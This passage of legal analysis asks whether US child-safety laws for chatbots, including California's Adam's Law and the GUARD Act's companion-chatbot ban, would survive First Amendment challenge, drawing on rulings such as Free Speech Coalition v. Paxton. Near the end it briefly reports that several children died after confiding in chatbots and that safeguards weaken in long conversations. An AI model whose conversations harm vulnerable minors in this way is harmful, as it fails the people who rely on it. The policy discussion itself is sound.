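Governments have the most room to regulate sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to that material and the law burdened adults only incidentally. A government could cite this ruling to defend a law requiring age checks for sexual role play with a chatbot.

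Most of what teenagers read on a chatbot is legal for them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. FIRE argues that age checks and time limits for chatbots repeat what states tried with social media. Courts have since disagreed about those social media laws. In February 2026 a federal court blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors (DLA Piper, *Virginia’s social media time-limit law for minors blocked*, 2026). In June a judge blocked Nebraska's age verification and parental consent requirements but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's messages (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026).

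But that same month, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, attribute the decision to a "moral panic" and think courts are extending *Paxton* well beyond pornography. Bloomberg Government reports that the Supreme Court had also let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent while a challenge continued.

These rulings suggest that courts could strike down parts of a child-safety law and uphold others. The two-hour daily limit in California's Adam's Law resembles the Virginia rule that the court blocked. The California law's ban on push notifications looks more like a regulation of product design, and its provision for linked parental accounts is closer to Nebraska's dashboard. Its rule against chatbots expressing romantic interest in a child is based on content, but the state has a strong interest in preventing such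 speech, and the child could still discuss almost anything else.

The GUARD Act's ban on companion chatbots for under-18s is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Whether a chatbot counts as a companion can depend on whether users confide in it, and the ban would apply even to a 17-year-old whose parents approved. Under *Chiles*, supportive talk from a human counsellor is speech. The sponsors could answer that a counsellor has training and a licence to lose, that several children have died after confiding in chatbots, and that milder safeguards weaken in long conversations. Even under strict scrutiny, preventing such deaths would be a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about whether a complete ban is narrow enough. No court appears to have ruled on a law that limits what a chatbot may say to a child or requires age checks before a child can use one.
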